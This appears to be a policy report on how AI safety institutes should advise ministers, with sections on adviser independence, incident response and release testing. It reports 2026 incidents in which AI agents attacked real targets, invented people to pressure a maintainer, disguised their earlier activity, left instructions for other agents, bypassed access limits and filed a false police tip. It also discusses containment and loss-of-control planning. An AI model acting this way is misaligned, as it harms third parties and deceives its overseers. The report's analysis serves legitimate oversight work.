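Government testers face the same pressure, and they can lose access quickly. AISI reportedly went 17 days in the autumn without new American models. An institute can always justify avoiding a quarrel now on the grounds that the next model will matter more than this one. It also has a reputation to protect when it has raised a false alarm or, like AISI in the summer, has had an incident in its own testing. Concern for its reputation made the NRC slow to withdraw its hydrogen warning at Three Mile Island.

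### The case for staying close

An adviser who keeps away from ministers to stay independent may not be heard. David King had daily access to Tony Blair during the foot-and-mouth epidemic. In 2020 he had only the public's attention, while Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, could get a briefing in Downing Street at short notice. AISI's published letter to Andy Burnham had an effect within a day largely because he already listened to the people who wrote it.

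Closeness can also improve the advice. A tester who knows which options a minister is weighing can spend three weeks on the right question. The argument for closeness is even stronger inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face arose long before the model was finished, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Some people also told the Associated Press that moving nearer to Trump could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so the prospect of more money matters.

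AI institutes should therefore want to be present when ministers make decisions. Their independence depends more on who can edit their advice, block its publication or dismiss them. Vallance saw Boris Johnson constantly during the pandemic, but SAGE's secretariat, not Downing Street, wrote the minutes. The word "informally" in the account of CAISI's reporting to the White House is worrying, because an official reporting line would leave a record of what the White House had asked for, and Congress could demand to see it.

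### Safeguards, and the time they take

Most of the usual safeguards for advisers' independence barely slow advice down, because officials can set them up beforehand or carry them out after the decision.

| Safeguard | Time it takes during an emergency | Whose pressure it mainly resists |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | None, though passing the law may take years | Ministers' |
| Publication after a fixed delay | None before the decision | Ministers' and companies' |
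| Recorded dissent | A few minutes | Ministers', and that of colleagues who want agreement |
| Declared interests | None for experts already on a register; minutes for the rest | The adviser's own |
| A second body's review | A day for a narrow check; weeks or months for a full one | All of these |

**A statute** can set who appoints the head of an institute, how long they serve, and on what grounds a minister may dismiss them. Ed Humpherson could tell the Covid Inquiry that it had overstated a result partly because his office belongs to the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament and not to a minister. A fixed term would have made it harder to fire CAISSI's director within days. But a president can still try to override such protections. A US president may legally remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but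 in June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the commission without citing any of these grounds.

**A fixed delay before publication** works because officials choose it before they know the result. Publishing 30 days after the minister's decision, for example, would let the minister think in private and give the developer time to fix a weakness. If a detail is still dangerous on day 30, the institute can publish the rest and describe the kind of detail it left out, as METR did. A schedule also makes it easier to notice a missing report. If CAISSI had promised its reports within 30 days, Congress would have known on day 31 that one was missing and could have asked about that model by name.

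Advisers can **record dissent** in a sentence or two. METR's team was not unanimous about Anthropic's speed, and said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the old one. When dissent is on record, a politician who wants a softer answer has to persuade the dissenters as well as the chair. The minutes can leave out dissenters' names if they fear for their jobs.

Declarations of interest are easy to make, but they don't remove the interest. The engine makers had an interest in the 2010 volcanic ash limit, but excluding them would have left regulators with nobody who understood the engines. A declaration is useful because it shows whose claims need checking first. It should cover shares and salaries, but also free computing, shared offices and old friendships, which people in AI tend to have.

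**Review by a second body** is the safeguard that can seriously delay a decision. Anthropic issued a risk report in February 2026, and METR published its review in May. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but judged that the report's evidence did not establish this. A review on that timescale is far too slow for a model due for release within days. But METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which a new reader with the raw answers could have found in an afternoon. In an emergency, the second body should therefore get the data and the list of assumptions on the first day, check a few points that could change the decision, and finish the full review after the minister has acted.

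The reviewer also has to be independent of the body it reviews. METR receives some of its funding from AISI, so it is a better check on Anthropic than on AISI. The British and American institutes could review each other's urgent findings, since neither answers to the other's politicians. But either government could stop the exchange, as the White House's request in September suggests. Each institute therefore also needs a reviewer in its own country, such as a university group with security clearances and a signed contract.

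## Advising during an AI incident, and what must be ready beforehand

A reviewer with security clearance and a signed contract must also be reachable outside office hours, when incidents often start. On a Saturday in July 2026, an AI model sent a false tip to a police website. The following Saturday, agents that AISI was testing began to act against real people. On a Thursday night in November, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's pensions and benefits, discovered an attack.

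| | AISI's hacking test | False police tip | Attack on the DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 25 to 28 July | 18 July | On or before 26 November |
| Detection | 28 July, in the morning | By 7 October | 26 November, at night |
| Report | AISI told the authorities the same day and the public on 4 August | Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October | The DWP confirmed a deliberate attack on 28 November |
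| Advice or statement | AISI urged organisations to keep up basic defences | Anthropic briefed the White House | The prime minister called the attack AI-enabled on 30 November |

### AISI's own test

While comparing two practice networks, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

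On Tuesday 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had been going on since Saturday. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, and the alert came only because an agent had used that network, so an agent with an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer.

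AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other authorities that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In its public account a week later, AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how likely such behaviour was outside its tests, or when the agent had understood that its targets were real. It advised organisations to keep up basic defences and take care when checking external code. This advice was dull but well chosen, because it was sound whatever the answers turned out to be.

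AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes it would make before restarting them. On 1 October, AISI reported that, with help from the NCSC, it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. Naming the changes in August was sensible, because a team under pressure to test the next model could otherwise have decided that it had done enough. But the pause meant that for about two months AISI could do less of the testing that ministers rely on, while developers kept releasing models.

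Explaining the agents' behaviour took longer still. In August AISI already knew that it had given some agents faulty instructions, which led them to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits. But this was only part of the explanation, because some agents had misbehaved even with the right instructions. On 23 October, 87 days after the alert, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of re-creating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. An adviser who had stopped at the faulty instructions would have told ministers that this was a testing mistake,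 giving them no reason to worry about the models.

AISI was investigating its own failure, which is awkward for a body that judges other people's safety. It planned an outside review by METR. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's, and called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement is more convincing because Anthropic had an obvious interest in blaming AISI's set-up instead.

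### Eighty-one days to reach the police

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

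Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had submitted sensitive forms, used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

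The judgement that the impact was minimal may well be right, but the impact was limited partly by luck. If the website had forwarded the tip in July, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them where it came from. Anthropic also withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders couldn't ask them whether they agreed.

The White House heard about these cases from the company whose model caused them. This is hard to avoid in the first hours of an incident, because only the company has the transcripts. An AI institute can still ask to read a sample of the transcripts before an official repeats the company's description in public.

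### What ministers knew about the DWP attack

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took some services offline as a precaution after its staff detected the attack. On Friday 27 November the prime minister's office said there was no evidence that a "malicious actor" had targeted other departments. On Saturday the DWP confirmed that somebody had deliberately tried to get into its systems, but said it had no evidence that they had compromised anyone's personal details. The DWP was still paying pensions and benefits, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026).

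On Monday Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack that used AI tools. Later in the same answer he went further, "confirming" that AI had played a part. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noticed the difference and pointed out that Burnham had not described the attack or explained whether AI had helped human hackers or acted by itself. The Prime Minister's Office was more careful in its written announcement, which went no further than "suggested" and said that investigations were continuing.

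Speed is evidence of AI, but hackers have used ordinary automated tools for decades. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of AI-enabled attacks are this fast and so are 20% of other attacks. If 50% of all serious attacks use AI, a fast one has an 80% chance of being AI-enabled. If only 10% do, the chance is 31%. Investigators may have had other evidence that they kept private, but on speed alone, "likely" would have been the strongest word they could defend. To confirm that the attacker used AI, they would need something like the attacker's files or a developer's record of the attacker's account.

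Most of the DWP's work that weekend was the same either way. It had to close the route in, find out what the attacker had touched and restore its services. One urgent step depended on the answer: asking AI developers to look for the attacker's account, block it and keep its records. A suspicion is enough to justify that request, so nobody needed to confirm the answer by Monday.

Friday's "no evidence" statement was also less informative than it sounded. One day after the discovery, it could have meant that staff had searched every department's systems or that they had hardly started. Writing "we have checked six of 24 departments and found nothing" would have taken no longer, and ministers would have known how much reassurance to take from it.

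Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. All three make sense whether or not the attacker used AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether its own services should be covered.

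### The questions that come first

#### Is it still going on?

Switching off the machine may not end an incident. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reported that a server set up during the same tests had offered harmful files on the public internet, although the arrangement did not work. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what was left. Advisers should therefore ask whether the agent is still running and what it left behind, including accounts, messages, files and copies of passwords.

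In the first call, they should also ask the developer to stop deleting records. In September, a security company spent 48 hours tracing reported activity by OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. The investigators had only public data, and the agents' methods had erased some records or put them out of reach (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). They could not rule out that the agents had got into sensitive data, but might have been able to with the developer's own logs.

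The first search after an incident can miss affected organisations. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had got into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The set included a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

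Two teams can estimate how much they have missed if they search separately. If one finds *A* cases, the other finds *B*, and *M* cases appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N = A × B / M

Suppose the teams find ten and eight cases, of which five are the same. The estimated total is 16 (10 × 8 ÷ 5), and the teams have found 13 between them, so about three are missing. Ecologists use this method to count fish. It works only if the searches are independent. Two teams with the same incomplete set of transcripts would agree perfectly and miss any case not in those transcripts.

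#### What caused it?

Ministers will ask on the first day why the incident happened, and it helps to split the question in two. Advisers can often find out within hours what allowed the incident, such as an open internet connection, and remove it, but they may need months to learn why the model behaved as it did. If they present the first answer as the whole explanation, ministers may allow the same model to run elsewhere with a similar connection.

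#### Can anyone contain it?

How to respond to an AI incident depends on who controls the computers running the AI. AISI could stop its agents in an hour because they were running on its own machines. A developer can block a customer's account. If the attacker is running an open-weight model, advice has to concentrate on protecting the targets.

Containment can hurt the public too. The DWP's online services were still down on 1 December, five days after the attack came to light. Advisers who recommend switching something off should also specify the conditions for switching it back on, as AISI did for its tests.

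#### Could it happen elsewhere?

In July, more than one company had already had an incident. The day after AISI's alert, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in its own hacking tests, and Anthropic announced its three cases a day later. In October, two months after AISI published its lessons, agents in a test involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but got no private data. Epoch AI describes this incident in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

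AISI could have warned other testers on 28 July without knowing the cause. It would have been enough to tell them to check whether their agents could reach the open internet and what the agents had done there. An AI institute should have a list of people to warn, and should warn them on the first day.

### What to have ready

**Duty rosters.** Staffing one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.5 people working 37 hours each, or about six after holidays and illness. It is cheaper to have six people take turns being on call for a week at a time. An institute that always wants a hacking specialist, someone who knows how the models work and someone who can brief a minister on call would need about 18 people on its rosters. AISI is big enough to manage this. CAISSI has a much smaller budget and would probably have to share a roster with a security agency.

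The roster should also name another body to write the advice to ministers if the institute itself caused the incident, as AISI did in July. In Britain, the NCSC is the obvious choice.

Outside experts need clearance, a contract and an assigned subject before an incident begins. Two experts for each subject are better than one, since the first may be unavailable. The list of experts should also show who employs them.

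**Channels to developers.** If an intruder or an AI agent gets into a company's internal systems, it may be able to read the company's email. Each side therefore needs phone numbers and devices that don't depend on those systems. The developer should also name somebody with the authority to shut down a model at any time, because a duty engineer who has to wake the chief executive first could lose an hour.

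**Thresholds** should be simple enough for a tired person to apply. An institute might call its duty adviser whenever a model acts outside the system it was supposed to stay in, and wake a minister if people could be harmed, if nobody can stop the activity, or if it has reached a second organisation. AISI's July case would have met at least one condition for waking a minister, but a threshold based on damage alone would have missed it because nobody came to harm.

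Exercises test whether these preparations work. American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. An AI institute could ring AI developers without notice every three months and time how long it takes to reach an engineer who can open the logs. Once a year it could run a full exercise with ministers. Some exercises should turn out to be false alarms, so that staff also practise standing down. Exercise messages need clear labels and a separate system so that nobody mistakes them for real ones, as happened in 1979 when a NORAD training tape set off warnings of a Soviet missile attack.

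An exercise is also of little use if nobody fixes the problems it exposes. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and officials drew 22 lessons from it. By June 2020, with a real pandemic under way, they had fully dealt with eight of them.

### Where the published plans disagree

Most published plans for AI emergencies concentrate on one kind of emergency. *Preparing for AI security incidents* (2025), from the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, covers the emergency powers a government would need. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarises several papers on losing control of an AI system, published in 2025 by the American research organisation RAND. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined the institutions it would need. Another RAND team stressed readiness inside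 organisations and coordination between them, and a third paper examined drastic technical measures such as shutting down the internet.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, object that plans like these cover one danger in depth and leave out the others. They also think governments rely too much on prediction. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any expected less than once in 100,000 years. They propose imagining many different crises and working out what a government would need to be able to do in each. A government would then start with the abilities that help in most of them.

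In a pilot study, researchers found that coordination ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking that it has working relationships with developers and foreign regulators. Both steps cost little. But the ranking changed when the researchers counted only measures that would stop a crisis by themselves. Coordination met that standard in 4% of the scenarios, compared with 32% for the ability to contain AI systems already in use.

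These numbers are tentative, as the researchers emphasise. They had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and had done the ratings themselves. One of their conclusions also looks too strong. In some loss-of-control scenarios they judged 12 of the 13 abilities essential, and they infer that a government lacking any one of these is no better off than a government with none. But in July one careful maintainer and a general-purpose alarm helped a lot, even though AISI had no proper monitoring.

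Gruetzemacher puts containment first. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he wants people to authorise increasingly severe steps, which would begin with closer monitoring and isolation and could end with shutting off electricity. He also warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, because the system might have left copies of itself elsewhere.

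The distinction between accident and resistance is reasonable in principle but would be hard to apply in the first hour. AISI's agent was trying to complete the task AISI had given it, but it deceived people and edited its earlier activity to look harmless, as a resisting agent might. Investigators needed almost three months to explain its conduct. Advisers choosing how to contain an agent on the first night will do better to consider which steps they can reverse than what the agent intended.

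Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that a response should still work when both are poor. That might be true of a small automatic cut-off, but it is hard to accept for a national power cut, because a false alarm would itself cause a disaster. Detection was also the slow part in two of the 2026 cases, taking about three days in AISI's test and possibly several weeks for the police tip.

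The plans also differ on triggers. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately set none, and warn that arguments about whether an incident has crossed a threshold can delay the response. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers would need exact thresholds to work. China has added AI to its existing emergency system, and the national emergency plan it revised in February 2025 lists AI security alongside older dangers. Chinese emergency planning generally sorts events into four levels of severity, and the level determines which tier of government takes charge. This makes it clear who leads. Mengesha and colleagues found no such clarity in Britain, where no body is responsible for working out what abilities the government needs for AI emergencies. The drawback of China's approach is that officials have to judge the severity first. AISI's July incident would have ranked near the bottom of any scale based on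 damage, although AISI had never seen models target real people like this before.

A government can act before settling these arguments. It can name a lead body this month and require automatic cut-offs on its own test systems, where a false alarm would delay testing by a few hours. An automatic block on unexpected outgoing traffic might have ended AISI's incident on the Saturday.

### An illustrative schedule for an incident

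Everything in this schedule is invented. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, a developer calls an AI institute to report that one of the developer's agents, while collecting health statistics, has broken into the booking systems of three hospitals. Times in the schedule are counted from this call.

| Deadline | Product | Checks | Claims advisers may not yet make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour: Friday, 10 p.m. | A telephone briefing and five written lines: what has happened, who is in charge, what they have switched off, what nobody knows, and when the next update will come | Ring the developer back on a number already on file. Ask one hospital to confirm the break-in. | "It is over." "Only three hospitals are affected." "The agent took no patient data." |
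| 24 hours: Saturday, 9 p.m. | A one-page brief with options, and a warning to other developers and testers | Compare the developer's logs with the hospitals' own. List everything the agent left behind. | "We know the cause." "No other hospital is affected", without the number checked |
| 72 hours: Monday, 9 p.m. | A written assessment with probabilities and confidence levels, and a draft public statement | Have two teams search separately for more cases. Send the list of assumptions to an outside expert. | "We know why the model did this." "Other models wouldn't." "The repair works." |
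| Two weeks | A report with a timeline, the repairs made and the conditions for a restart | Try to reproduce the behaviour in a closed system. Ask an independent reviewer to challenge the main findings. | "It can't happen again." A full explanation, unless the tests support one |

The one-hour briefing is short because its main purpose is to get a decision about what to switch off. The minister may have to choose between disconnecting the hospitals' booking systems, which would disrupt Saturday's appointments, and leaving them connected with someone watching. The adviser can recommend a reversible step, such as disconnecting them until 6 a.m., before knowing much about the agent.

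The developer may also have to file reports under several laws, each with its own deadline. Those reports should not delay the telephone call, and the institute should not wait for them.

By Monday, ministers will want to make a public statement. The draft can confirm the break-in, explain what patients should do and give the number of hospitals checked. If somebody asks whether the agent acted on its own, the accurate answer will probably be that the logs suggest it did, but investigators are still testing other explanations. The institute should give the minister that answer in writing, because a minister who improvises may say the logs confirm it.

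The institute doesn't promise to identify a cause in the two-week report, because AISI needed 87 days to publish one even though it had full access to its own machines. The report should give a date for the next report and include a few forecasts that the institute can score later, such as the chance that somebody will find a fourth affected hospital within three months.

### An illustrative schedule for a release

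In this second invented case, a developer gives the institute access to a new model on a Monday morning and plans to release it two weeks later. That leaves ten working days, enough for automated tests, some agent tasks and a short attempt by experts to break the safeguards, but not for a trial with novices.

| Deadline | Product | Checks | Claims advisers may not yet make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A message to the minister's office confirming the questions, the version and the date of the brief | Run a few tasks on an older model whose results are known, to test the equipment. Write the wording for negative results. | Anything about what the new model can do |
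| Day 3 | Half a page on any alarming success, marked unconfirmed | Read the full log of each success | A success rate. "Nothing to worry about." |
| Day 6 | Main findings, with ranges | Have a second team use a different practice network. Give old and new models the same computing budget. | "The safeguards hold." "It could break into a well-defended bank." |
| Day 8 | A draft for the developer and an outside reviewer | Ask both for factual errors and missing assumptions. Repeat the most important tasks on the final version. | "These results apply to the released model", if the developer is still changing it |
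| Day 10, noon | A one-page brief with options, delivered in person | Confirm the version again. Record dissent. File the forecasts. | "It can't do this." "It is safe." |

Hearing from the testers on day 3 matters most if the news is bad. A minister who learns then that the model may be able to break into company networks has a week and a half to warn likely targets or talk to the developer. If the testers save the same finding for a polished brief on day 10, only the weekend is left. Some early warnings will turn out to be caused by faults in the equipment, so the minister's office has to agree beforehand not to announce anything based on one.

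Access often starts late. If the developer takes three days to get the model working on the institute's systems, the testers should cover fewer subjects and keep the second team, because a confirmed answer to one question is more useful to a minister than unconfirmed answers to four. The brief should list the subjects they dropped.

The developer may also send a new version on day 9. The testers can repeat perhaps five tasks overnight, choosing those whose results would change the minister's decision. If the results match, the advisers can rely on the earlier work and mention the change in the brief. If they don't, the main finding on day 10 is that the institute has tested a different model from the one the public will get, and the first option in the brief should be to ask the developer for another week.
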